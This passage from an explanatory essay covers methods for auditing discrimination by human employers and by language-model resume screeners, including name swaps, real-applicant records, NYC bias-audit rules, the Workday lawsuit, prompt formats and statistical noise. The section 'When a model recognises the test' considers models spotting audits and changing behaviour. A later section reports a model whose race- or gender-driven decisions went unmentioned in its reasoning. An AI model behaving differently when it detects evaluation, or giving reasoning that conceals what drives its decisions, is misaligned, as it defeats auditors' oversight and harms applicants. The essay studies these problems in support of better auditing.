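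Another reply is that an employer who contacts fewer applicants because of their perceived race has engaged in disparate treatment, whether or not many Black job seekers would have applied there. By that standard, Kline and colleagues estimated that employers discriminated against Black names in at least 7% of the jobs in their experiment. They think it unclear whether audit statistics alone would win a lawsuit, but suggest that regulators could use them to decide whom to investigate. I find this reply convincing for anyone who wants to know whether employers are breaking the law, but measuring how much discrimination lowers Black employment still requires knowing where people apply.

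### Resumes, postings and models in audits of language models

An auditor of language models faces the same choices but has more freedom, because the resumes don't have to answer real job advertisements. Auditors often use whatever resumes are easy to get. Wang and colleagues used real resumes from three industries, and Castleman and colleagues tested some that people had posted on Reddit. Such collections represent people who put their resumes online, who may be younger, be more technical or have more trouble finding work than a given employer's applicants. Gaebler and colleagues avoided this problem by auditing models with real applications.

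Other auditors have a model write the resumes. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 100 invented candidates and five job orders. Each candidate has a neutral version and nine others that add a signal such as gender, age or disability. The researchers included candidates who didn't match the jobs so that the audit could also catch a screener promoting unqualified people. This is a sensible way to cover both sides of a threshold, but the researchers chose the mix of strong and weak candidates. The pass rates and gaps apply to that mix, and an employer's applicants may have a quite different one.

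Reusing a few base profiles narrows the sample further. An auditor who scores a dozen profiles under a thousand names has 12,000 decisions but only 12 careers. If the effect of a name varies between profiles with a standard deviation of τ, then using k profiles leaves an error in the average effect of about

τ / √k

When τ is 5 points, the error is 1.4 points with 12 profiles, however many names the auditor tries, and 0.3 points with 300 profiles. The formula also assumes that the profiles are a random sample of the resumes the auditor cares about, so an auditor who tests a dozen software engineers' resumes learns little about how the model treats nurses.

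Gao and colleagues used a broad sample of jobs but left the job descriptions out of their prompts, so their audit describes decisions a screener makes without the job's requirements. Such a screener might rely more on the name because it has less other information, or might approve nearly everyone, which would hide a bias. An auditor could check for these effects by rerunning some of the postings with their full text.

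Audits probably differ most from real hiring in the model they test. Most audits test general-purpose models, while many employers buy a screening product. In a court filing summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the software company Workday describes three features that compare applications with jobs or find past applicants for recruiters. Workday says that two companies built these features using different training data, and that each customer decides which to switch on and how to configure them. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, so even an audit of one vendor would have to sample many configurations.

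Yashwant and colleagues use a smaller model that ranks resumes by their similarity to the job description. They consider this model representative of the core of commercial products. That may be true of the ranking step, but a customer's filters and settings also affect who advances. An audit of a general-purpose model most closely represents what happens when a recruiter pastes resumes into a chatbot. For a commercial product built on the same model, the audit shows a risk worth testing for.

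### Evidence from real applicants

Researchers can avoid most of these choices if a vendor gives them its records. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants for employers. The records cover about 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people submitted for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

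The pymetrics tool assessed applicants through 12 or 16 online games that measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. It was not a language model and did not use resumes. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model then scored each applicant from 0 to 1, and Bommasani and colleagues counted a score above 0.5 as a recommendation. They had no access to applicants' names, so they relied on the 40% of applicants who had reported their race.

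They tested for adverse impact with the federal "four-fifths rule". A position has adverse impact on a group if the tool recommends that group less than 80% as often as the most recommended group, and the difference is statistically significant. They applied the test first to all applications together and then to each position with enough data.

| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Ratio to White rate | Positions with adverse impact on the group |
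|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 0.5% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 0.8% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 10.6% |

The pooled ratios are all well above 0.8, so a pooled audit would have raised no concern. Yet 25.87% of applications from Black applicants and 14.74% of those from Asian applicants went to positions with adverse impact on their group. If the tool had recommended these applicants at the same rate as the most recommended group in those positions, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have advanced.

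Pooling can hide such differences because they cancel out. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* describes a hypothetical tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Suppose 100 Black and 100 White applicants apply for each job, and the tool recommends 60% of the White applicants each time. If it recommends 80% of the Black applicants for the warehouse job and 40% for the finance job, both groups have a pooled rate of 60%, but the ratio of the Black rate to the White rate for the finance job is 0.67.

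The 25.87% figure is a share of applications, although the Stanford summary gives it as a share of applicants. The share of Black applicants who applied to at least one position with adverse impact was 30.7%. The 25.87% figure also doesn't show that Black job seekers are drawn to the worst positions. A difference is more likely to be statistically significant when more people apply, so the test will tend to pick out popular positions and miss similar disparities at small ones. The positions with adverse impact received an average of about 490 Black applications each, roughly three times as many as the others. Adverse impact is a reason to investigate rather than proof of illegal discrimination, since the employer may be able to show that the games predict performance. Bommasani and colleagues had no data on whether they do.

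Avoiding biased employers, which Heckman discusses, is harder when many of them use the same vendor. Bommasani and colleagues found 42 models that screened applicants for more than one company. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were not recommended for any, which is more than expected if the decisions were independent. In the data from Kline and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, repeated rejections were about as common as expected by chance.

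That contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because Kline and colleagues designed their fictitious applicants to be similarly appealing, so there was little reason for any of them to fail everywhere. Real applicants differ in ability, so some would be rejected repeatedly even by unrelated screeners. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't measure applicants' quality and that this affects their finding on repeated rejection, but not their finding on adverse impact.

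### Disparate impact outside the name

The pymetrics tool produced large racial disparities without using names. A name-swap audit of a resume screener would miss disparities of this kind, and testing more pairs or better names wouldn't help. If a screener ignores the name, both copies of every resume get the same score, even if the screener rejects graduates of certain colleges or everyone from certain postcodes.

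The wording of a resume can also keep an audit from finding a gap. Yashwant and colleagues cite a 2018 report by Dastin that an internal recruiting tool at Amazon had learned to penalise resumes containing the word "women's". An audit that compared men's and women's names on otherwise identical resumes would have found no gap from this penalty, because the word would have appeared in both copies or in neither.

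An auditor can swap other features instead, such as the address or the college, but this provides only half of what is needed. If the features act separately,

gap due to a feature = effect of the feature on the pass rate × difference between the groups in how common it is

Suppose an address in a poor neighbourhood lowers the pass rate by 6 points, and 40% of Black applicants but only 10% of White applicants live in one. The address then adds 1.8 points to the selection gap. Swapping addresses on resumes can measure the 6-point effect, but the 40% and 10% have to come from data on real applicants. The auditor also has to think of testing addresses, whereas a comparison of real selection rates includes the effects of every feature, even those the auditor doesn't know about.

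### What New York City's bias audits compute

New York City's Local Law 144 requires a comparison of the second kind. Employers may not use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary. New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculation. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor computes

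impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

separately for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of them. In an example in New York City's *The Rules of the City of New York*, an employer's tool selects 412 of 797 White applicants and 170 of 390 Black applicants, giving Black applicants an impact ratio of 0.84. The rule sets no minimum ratio that a tool must reach.

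The applicants in this calculation have different resumes as well as different races, so the ratio combines disparate treatment with disparate impact. In the earlier example of a screener that rejects people with long employment gaps, a name-swap audit finds no difference, while the city's method gives an impact ratio of 0.88 (70% ÷ 80%). But the city's method can also miss a penalty on Black names that a name swap would detect, because if the employer's Black applicants have stronger resumes, the two effects can cancel and leave a ratio of 1.

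For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group scoring above the median for the whole sample. An employer who interviews only the top tenth uses a much higher cut-off, where the gap between groups may be quite different. In the earlier example, the model's scores averaged 60 for both groups but varied more for Black names. Equal shares of both groups score above the median of 60, so the impact ratio is 1. At a cut-off of 70, the pass rate is 25.2% for Black names and 15.9% for the other group, a ratio of 0.63.

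The rule requires historical data from the tool's actual use and allows test data only when there isn't enough historical data for a statistically significant audit. It doesn't prescribe how to create test data, though the summary must explain how the data was created. A company with a new tool could apparently submit the results of a name-swap audit. Its published ratio would look like other companies' ratios but would measure only the effect of the name, because both groups would have the same resumes.

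These audits are also subject to selection bias. The rule covers a tool only if its output is the sole basis for a decision, counts for more than any other criterion, or overrides other conclusions. Bommasani and colleagues cite research showing that employers use their discretion in deciding whether the law applies to them. The published audits therefore come from employers who decided that they were covered, and may not represent the tools in use. Bommasani and colleagues also criticise the rule's example for pooling a vendor's data from several employers, which can hide disparities in individual positions.

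### The Workday lawsuit

The best-known American lawsuit over automated screening also concerns disparate impact. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. He says he was rejected for more than 100 jobs that he was qualified to do. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination in July 2024 but let the disparate-impact claims proceed. A name-swap audit would do little to help prove the disparate-impact claims.

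In May 2025, Lin allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim as a group. This was a preliminary step, and Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the bar for it as low. HR Dive reports that Lin later rejected Workday's argument that the federal age discrimination law doesn't protect job applicants. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July 2026 Lin refused to let Workday appeal on the age claims before the case ended.

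The plaintiffs now want to represent nationwide classes of applicants in claims about race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny reports that Workday opposed this on November 10, 2026, and asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

Workday argues that employers, not Workday, decide whom to reject, and that for most of the 15,000 applicants there is no evidence that its AI features scored them. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data contained no ages. That is a serious gap because a disparate-impact case depends on comparing selection rates between groups.

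Workday also argues, less convincingly, that the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. People join a lawsuit like this because employers turned them down, so we would expect mostly rejections from both groups of employers even if the features made rejection more likely. Measuring the features' effect would require the outcomes of all applicants, including those who got interviews.

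## How candidates are presented to the screener

Employers often read applications in batches, and a language model may receive one resume, a pair or a whole list, together with instructions. The number of resumes and the instructions can change the measured contact gap even if the names, resumes and jobs stay the same.

### Competition and suspicion in field audits

Bertrand and Mullainathan sent most employers four resumes, two with Black names and two with White names. Each applicant therefore competed with one name of the same race and two of the other. *Do Comparisons of Fictional Applicants Measure Discrimination When Search Externalities are Present?* (Phillips, 2019) argues that the racial gap in contact rates in such a design combines the effect of an applicant's own name with the effect of the other names in the batch.

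The other names could matter in either direction. If the employer has only one interview slot, a strong competitor may take it. But an employer may also judge the whole batch by its members, and advertise the job again if they look weak. Write β for the effect of an applicant's own name, and δ for the fraction of that effect that spills over onto each of the other applicants. If every vacancy receives equal numbers of Black and White names, then

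measured gap = β × (1 − δ)

The audit overstates discrimination if δ is negative, because competitors crowd each other out, and understates it if δ is positive.

Phillips estimated the spillovers using other details that researchers assigned to each applicant independently, such as the addresses in the Boston and Chicago experiment. In a 2017 draft of the paper, Phillips found that doubling the median income of the competitors' neighbourhoods raised an applicant's contact rate by 4.6 percentage points, almost as much as it raised the competitors' own rate. One experiment gives an imprecise estimate, but in data pooled from several experiments, applicants also got more replies when they competed with better applicants.

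In the published version, adjusting for spillover between applicants increased measured discrimination by 30% on average. That corresponds to a δ of about 0.23 and would raise the 3.2-point gap in Boston and Chicago to about 4.2 points. The adjustment assumes that the effect of a name spills over onto other applicants in the same proportion as the effect of an address. An employer who thinks less of a batch because of one poor address may not react the same way to one Black name, so the size of the correction is quite uncertain.

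Researchers can avoid the problem by sending one application to each job, or by randomizing the name on each application independently of the others. Kline and colleagues sent pairs, so the gap they measured may also be too small. But a few fictitious applications probably matter less at a large company with many real applicants.

Several similar applications can also make an employer suspicious, so field researchers vary the layouts and leave time between applications. In *Infrequent Identity Signals and Detection Risks in Audit Correspondence Studies*, Balfe, Button and colleagues (2021) give an example of these precautions failing. They emailed 118 American mortgage loan officers four times each, about a week apart. Each officer heard from two same-gender couples and two different-gender couples, in random order.

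| Email | Replies to different-gender couples | Replies to same-gender couples | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70.8% | 42.9% | 27.9 |
| Second | 73.7% | 50.8% | 22.9 |
| Third | 72.1% | 60.4% | 11.7 |
| Fourth | 26.2% | 42.9% | −16.7 |

Using all four emails, and adjusting for their other details, Balfe and colleagues estimated a gap of 11.4 points. The estimate rose to 27.2 points when they used only the first two emails and dropped any second email from a same-gender couple. Nobody knows how many officers suspected a test, and each percentage in the table is based on only about 60 emails. But the gap changed by 45 points between the first email and the last, which is hard to attribute to chance.

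### Four ways to ask a model

A model that scores each resume in a separate session can't compare the applicants or treat two identical careers as suspicious. Both can happen when an auditor puts several resumes in one prompt or a recruiter pastes a folder of them into a single chat.

Auditors mostly use four formats:

| Format | The model receives | The model returns | The auditor compares |
|---|---|---|---|
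| Rating | One resume | A score, such as 1 to 5 | Average scores |
| Decision | One resume | Yes or no | Shares of "yes" |
| Choice | Two resumes | The better candidate | How often each group wins |
| Ranking | A list of resumes | An order of priority | Average positions |

When the model gives each applicant a rating or a decision, it can treat all of them well or all of them badly. When it has to choose between applicants or rank them, it can favor some only by disfavoring others. The positions in a strict ranking of four candidates always add up to ten, for example, so moving one group up moves another down. An auditor therefore can't tell from the ranking alone whether the model favors Black applicants or penalizes White ones.

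Comparisons can also reveal preferences too small to affect a rating. A model might give two equally qualified candidates the same 4 out of 5, but if it has to pick one, its choice could depend on the name or on the order in which the candidates appear. If ties are allowed, the model doesn't have to choose arbitrarily, but the auditor learns little if it ties everyone.

### Position bias

Position bias is a tendency to favour a candidate because of where they appear in the prompt. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) documents it in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now obsolete. The researchers designed prompts in which a target candidate should have won about half the time, then listed the same candidates in six orders. The target's chance of being chosen changed markedly with the order, and with GPT-4 it was often close to zero or one.

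Labels can produce a similar effect. In *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026), a model trained to find the resume that matched a job did best when that resume came first. But the first resume always had the label "A". When the researchers shuffled the labels, they found that a preference for "A" explained much of the advantage. An auditor who labels candidates therefore needs to vary the labels separately from the positions.

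The usual remedy for position bias is counterbalancing, or presenting each candidate in each position equally often. The advantage of being listed first then cancels out of the average scores, just as a difference in resume quality cancels out when an auditor swaps the names on the resumes. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) uses counterbalancing to test whether models prefer resume summaries they wrote themselves.

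A forced choice can still hide a preference for one name, as it does when the resumes are unequal. If position affects the choice much more than the name does, the model picks the first candidate in both orders, and each name wins once. An auditor should therefore also report how often reversing the order changed the winner.

### Does the format reverse the result?

Earlier audits disagree about whether models favour or penalise minority applicants, sometimes even for the same model. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) suggests that differences in format explain some of the disagreement. The benchmark has 600 requests for financial help with medical bills, rent or education, under names that signal race and gender. Fourteen models rated the requests from 1 to 5, ranked them in groups, and divided $10,000 among the people in each group.

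When the models rated requests one at a time, they gave Black claimants 0.09 points more than White ones, Hispanic claimants 0.06 more and Asian claimants 0.05 more. When they ranked claimants side by side, they put Asian claimants 0.067 positions behind White ones. Hispanic claimants were 0.044 positions behind, but the confidence interval just included zero, and Black claimants fared about the same as White ones. The reversal is small and statistically clear only for Asian claimants. Moving a White claimant from just behind an Asian one to just ahead in one list out of 30 would produce a gap of that size.

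Presentation had a larger effect on how the models divided money. In transparent groups, where the requests differed only by name, the median model gave everyone the same amount every time. In disguised groups, each person also had a different story, and the median model split the money equally only 2% of the time when race varied. The average racial gap rose from $36 to $121. Lukk concludes that audits with matched applications understate disparities.

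That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison probably exaggerates the difference. These averages ignore the direction of each model's gap, so random differences between groups raise the averages instead of cancelling out. A model that always splits the money equally has no such random differences.

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Siddharth Vohra and Manikandan Ravikiran tested whether the reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They combined 12 base profiles per field from AgentFairBench with 40 full names, five for each sex in each of four racial groups. They sent 40,726 requests to five models: Claude Sonnet 5, Qwen3.5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models rated single applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked groups of four with ties allowed.

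Some of these groups were matched, with one profile appearing under four names. Others were disguised, with four profiles of different quality. Disguise creates a difficulty, because a Black applicant who ranks below a White one may simply have a worse record. Vohra and Ravikiran solved this by balancing race, quality and position across groups. A set of four prompts could look like this, with 1 for the best profile and 4 for the worst:

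| Prompt | Listed first | Listed second | Listed third | Listed fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | White, 1 | Black, 2 | Hispanic, 3 | Asian, 4 |
| B | Black, 3 | White, 4 | Asian, 1 | Hispanic, 2 |
| C | Hispanic, 4 | Asian, 3 | White, 2 | Black, 1 |
| D | Asian, 2 | Hispanic, 1 | Black, 4 | White, 3 |

Across the four prompts, each race appears once in every position and once at every level of quality. The effects of quality and position therefore cancel out when the auditor averages over all four prompts, though no single prompt allows a fair comparison.

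The reversal did not appear. Vohra and Ravikiran had planned 36 comparisons, covering three minority groups and women in each field and format. None remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. In hiring, models rated Black-named applicants 0.047 points higher than White-named ones (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.092), about half the advantage in FairFund-Bench. When making yes-or-no decisions, models shortlisted 56% of applications overall, and the rates for the two groups differed by only 0.2 percentage points.

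In disguised hiring rankings, the difference between Black and White applicants was 0.008 positions, with an interval from −0.044 to 0.060. That is precise enough to rule out a ranking penalty as large as the one for Asian claimants in FairFund-Bench, but the lending and triage results are too imprecise to rule one out. Vohra and Ravikiran also note that they allowed ties, so their design would not reproduce FairFund-Bench's reversal if the reversal came partly from forcing models to rank equal claimants. They reran some of the original aid requests on their five models and got gaps in the same directions as Lukk's, but the intervals included zero.

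List order had a clearer effect than race. Candidates listed first in disguised groups gained 0.11 places in the ranking, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.18. That gain was 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect on rankings. This difference could be due to chance, so order mattered at least about as much as race or gender, but not reliably more. Order could also matter to real applicants, since a recruiter who pastes in resumes as they arrive may give an advantage to whoever applied first.

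### When a model recognises the test

A model that recognises an audit may behave differently, as a suspicious employer might. To measure recognition, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model one of its earlier requests in a new session and asked what the request was for. Some questions were multiple-choice, with a test of fairness among the options, and others were open-ended.

| What the request contained | Called a fairness test, no list | Called a fairness test, with list |
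|---|---|---|
| Same profile, names from four races | 89% | 100% |
| Same profile and group, different hobby or neighbourhood | 89% | 100% |
| Different profiles, names from four races | 2% | 70% |
| Different profiles, names from one group | 5% | 74% |

The last row is a check on the question itself. Those prompts contained no contrast between races or sexes, so there was no fairness test to recognise. The models still chose "fairness test" 74% of the time when it was on the list of answers, which suggests that the list prompted the choice. The answers given without a list are more credible, although they were classified with a simple keyword rule. In those answers, the models nearly always recognised the transparent groups as fairness tests, rarely recognised the disguised ones, and never called an application shown on its own a fairness test.

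The models also gave equal ranks to every transparent group of four races. They did the same in every group where the candidates differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties were not specific to race and do not show that the models recognised the test and hid their preferences.

Lukk argues that equal splitting is specific to protected attributes, because models rarely split the money equally when otherwise identical requests gave different reasons for the hardship. But a model may consider those reasons relevant to who deserves help, such as whether someone lost a job through layoffs or through drinking. A hobby gives it no such reason to favor one person, so the hobby groups are a stronger control and a better guide to how a model treats candidates who should be equal.

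A simpler explanation is that the model gives equal candidates equal ranks when its instructions allow ties, as it should. A model that ignores race would do this, but so might one that favours White applicants whenever candidates' records differ. Matched groups with ties allowed therefore can't distinguish the two. They also can't show whether the model tied candidates because it recognised a test, since every group of identical profiles looked like one. Auditors can learn more by presenting candidates in separate sessions or disguising the groups.

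### Famous audit names

Names can also reveal that a resume is part of an audit. Lakisha and Jamal appear in the title of the best-known correspondence audit, and a language model has probably been trained on many descriptions of that study. The model may therefore associate the name Lakisha on a resume with discrimination research as well as race. It might compensate by rating the applicant more favorably, or it might reproduce the pattern that the research describes. Human recruiters could make the same connection, but few have seen as much writing about the study.

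Neither *FairFund-Bench* nor *The Audit Decides the Verdict* measures this effect, because both use names from Elder and Hayes's list instead of comparing famous audit names with others. Morla and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They used many of the Boston and Chicago names and, according to Vohra and Ravikiran, found no gap in a pilot with one model and the same base profiles. If the famous names had been hiding a large bias, it should have appeared when Vohra and Ravikiran switched to other names, but it did not. This is only a hint, because the two experiments used different models.

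A direct test would be cheap. The auditor would score the same profiles under famous Black names and under less famous ones that match them on perceived race, perceived class and token count, and do the same for White names. Then

effect of fame on the gap = gap with famous names − gap with matched names

Asking the screener what the request is for, under both sets of names, would help show whether recognition explains any difference. Until then, auditors can avoid the problem by leaving out the famous names.

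### Adding the employer's context

Most audits give the model a short, generic prompt, whereas a company may describe itself in the prompt and say how selective it wants to be. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether such details matter. They gave models real resumes for information technology jobs under different names, told the models not to discriminate, and asked whether to interview each candidate. In the more realistic version, they added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page.

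With the simple prompts, the instructions kept racial gaps close to zero. When the prompt described Meta, however, gaps in favour of Black candidates reached 6 to 9 percentage points for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and rose from 2 points to 11 for Mistral Small. Removing the phrases about diversity from the description made little difference, so the models were not simply following a stated preference for diverse applicants.

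The format also affected the gaps in the three commercial models. The gaps disappeared when the models had to reason step by step before answering, then returned when the prompt limited acceptances to the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 resumes for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender, and neither appeared in its reasoning, so reading the reasoning would not have exposed the problem.

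Some of these changes may come from a shift in the threshold rather than from stronger bias, although the applicant loses the interview either way. Telling a model to be selective moves the threshold, which changes how many candidates are close enough to it for a name to matter, and a company description might do the same. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone under the top-10% rule, so Karvonen and Marks used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet for that test. Recording the probability of "yes" under each prompt would show whether the effect of the name had grown or the candidates had only moved closer to the threshold.

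All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be less sensitive to context. Vohra and Ravikiran tested newer models, but only with minimal prompts, so their results don't show whether this is true. Employers would learn more from an audit that uses their actual prompt, including the job description, which Karvonen and Marks mostly left out.

### When one model summarises for another

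In some hiring systems, one model summarises the resume and another model or a recruiter decides from the summary. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues tested how a name could affect such a system. Four models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemma, summarised 1,073 synthetic resumes, each presented under eight names covering four racial groups and two sexes. Each summary had three factual sentences and a fourth that assessed how well the applicant suited the job.

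The summaries almost never included the applicant's first name, and never the surname or a gendered pronoun. But the name could still affect the wording of the summary. In one example, the assessment of the same candidate for a chief executive's job mentioned an "ability to direct staff" under one name and just listed "staff management" under another. An auditor who tested only the second model would have no name to swap, and so might miss this effect and conclude that the system was blind to race.

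To see whether such differences affected decisions, Nghiem and colleagues had two models score applicants for fit from 1 to 10, using the original resumes or summaries written by Gemma. The table shows how often changing the name moved an applicant across a pass mark of 6. If k of an applicant's eight versions pass, the share of name pairs with different outcomes is

k × (8 − k) / 28

| What the scoring model read | Scored by GPT-4o mini | Scored by Gemma |
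|---|---|---|
| Original resume | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Assessment sentence only | 8.8% | 10.2% |
| Full summary | 4.4% | 4.4% |

Some groups scored consistently higher than others when the models read the original resumes. When GPT-4o mini read only the assessment sentence, average scores did not detectably differ between groups, but changing the name moved more applicants across the pass mark. These changes largely cancelled out, so a contact gap could be close to zero even though many applicants would have had a different result under another name.

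The full summaries were much less of a problem. With GPT-4o mini as the scorer, they produced fewer changes than the original resumes, so the experiment doesn't show that summarising always makes decisions less stable. The strongest results apply to systems that pass on only an assessment, and the models are now old.

The name did not cause all of the changes, either. Nghiem and colleagues generated every summary twice under the same name, and the wording sometimes differed between runs. They then looked at cases where changing the name had an unusually large effect on the tone of the assessment sentence. In 72% to 88% of these cases, depending on the model and the measure of tone, running the model again under the same name also produced an unusually large change. An auditor who ran each version only once could easily have blamed the name for differences that would have appeared even if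 the name had stayed the same.

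## Telling a name effect from noise

A model that ignored names would still produce a small contact gap in most audits, because its answers vary between runs. A model that reacts to names may produce a gap because of the few names the auditor happened to choose. The auditor needs to know how large a gap these two causes could produce without any preference for one group.

### What pairing gains

In the audit by Gao and colleagues, each model judged 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in the name. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave both profiles the same answer in 22,628 pairs. It approved only the White-named profile in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443, so

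contact gap = (953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

Pairs with the same answer add equally to both contact rates and cancel out. Only the 1,396 discordant pairs show which group the model favoured. If it had favoured neither, we would expect about 698 discordant pairs each way, give or take 19. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from an even one. With b pairs favouring the White name and c favouring the Black name,

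χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186

Anything above 3.84 passes the usual 5% threshold. The standard error of the gap, with n pairs, is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n ≈ 0.155 points

GPT-3.5 Turbo approved 91% of profiles. At that rate, two unpaired samples of 24,024 profiles would give a standard error of 0.26 percentage points, and an unpaired audit would need 2.8 times as many profiles to be as precise as the paired one. Assuming a 50% approval rate would raise the unpaired standard error to 0.46 points and overstate the gain from pairing. Pairing helped more with GPT-4o mini, which approved 48% of profiles but had only 908 discordant pairs. An unpaired audit of that model would have needed about 13 times as many profiles to be as precise.

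### Many requests, few names

These standard errors treat the pairs as independent, but each posting appears in four pairs and each name in many more. If a model scores resumes with one name lower for some odd reason, the results for every pair with that name will shift in the same direction. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) shows that accounting for similar dependence, among the many questions about each passage in a reading test, made the standard error three times as large.

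The usual remedy is to cluster, treating all results that share a posting or a name as one group when calculating the standard error. Gao and colleagues clustered by posting and got a 95% interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo, almost the same as without clustering. This is expected because both profiles in a pair go to the same posting, so most of its effect cancels. They did not cluster by name, although the effects of individual names don't cancel, because the two profiles in a pair have different names.

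As with human recruiters, quirks of individual names add an error of s × √(2/k) to the gap, where s is the standard deviation of their effects and k is the number of names per group. If the auditor sends R requests with each name, and single decisions vary with a standard deviation of σ, then for unpaired requests

standard error of the gap = √(2s²/k + 2σ²/(kR))

Sending more requests shrinks only the second term. The table shows the result for ten names per group, with s at 2 points and a contact rate near 50%.

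| Requests per name | Requests per group | Standard error ignoring names | Standard error including names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 2.24 | 2.41 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.71 | 1.14 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 0.22 | 0.92 |
| 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.07 | 0.90 |

An auditor who sends a million requests per group and ignores differences between names will report a standard error about 13 times too small. These ten names can provide no more information than about 6,300 independent decisions, however many requests the auditor sends.

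Psychologists have the same problem when they use a few photographs to represent a racial group. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) notes that researchers seldom account for having sampled the photographs, despite numerous warnings. An auditor can fix this simply by averaging the results for each name, then comparing the ten averages in one group with the ten in the other. A mixed-effects model does something similar and also accounts for repeated profiles by giving each name and each profile its own random effect.

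Neither method helps much if there are very few names. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), an audit of how models judge company founders, used three names per gender for each of six origins and lists this as a limitation. A comparison of the men's names from two origins would rest on six averages, so the gap would have to reach 2.8 standard errors, instead of the usual 2, to be significant.

How much this matters depends on s, and the available estimates are small. For human employers, *A Discrimination Report Card* (2023) estimated that the standard deviation of contact rates across 76 first names was 1 percentage point, with nearly all of the variation due to race and sex. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran put the variation between names at 0.004 standard deviations of the models' scores.

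Even a modest s can matter when the gap is small, though. If s were 1 point for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Gao and colleagues used about 38 first names per race, the standard error would rise from 0.155 to about 0.28. The 2.12-point gap would still be clearly distinguishable from noise, but a gap of 0.4 points no longer would be.

An auditor can also directly measure the noise from names by comparing names within a group. *Bias in the Tails* uses differences between names of the same race as its baseline for judging differences between races. If two random halves of the White names often differ by a point, a one-point gap between White and Black names is weak evidence of a racial difference.

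### Repeat runs and temperature zero

Identical requests can get different answers even at temperature zero, a setting many auditors use on the assumption that the answers will match. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, researchers sent an open-weight model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

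The cause is rounding. If a computer adds 0.1 to an enormous number and then subtracts the enormous number, it gets 0, but if it subtracts first, it gets 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the server adds numbers, so the answer can depend slightly on how busy the server is. When the researchers made the order independent of batch size, all 1,000 answers matched, though the model ran more slowly.

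These small errors can change a one-word answer only for resumes where "yes" and "no" are almost equally likely, and those are also the resumes where a name is most likely to change the answer. Morla and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B at temperature zero on their own machine, and repeated requests got the same decision 99.5% of the time. If GPT-3.5 Turbo were equally consistent, about 120 of its 24,024 pairs would be discordant even if it ignored names. These pairs would tend to favor each group equally often, so they would add noise to the contact gap without biasing it.

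Models that companies host can be much less consistent, especially if the auditor can't set the temperature. When Morla and colleagues repeated identical requests to three of Anthropic's Claude models, they got the same score only 35% to 56% of the time.

Running each request several times and averaging the answers reduces this noise. With K runs,

variance of an averaged score = variance between resumes + run-to-run variance / K

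Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that run-to-run noise was usually the larger part of the noise when comparing two models on the same questions. Averaging over repeated runs can therefore help a great deal, but it doesn't reduce the noise that comes from the choice of resumes or names.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. Suppose a model approves a resume 70% of the time under a White name and 60% under a Black one. At temperature zero it will approve both, and the auditor will miss a 10-point gap. The auditor could keep the ordinary temperature and average repeated runs, or record the probability of "yes", which takes only one request and avoids the noise from random word choice. But if the employer uses temperature zero, applicants face the gap at that temperature.

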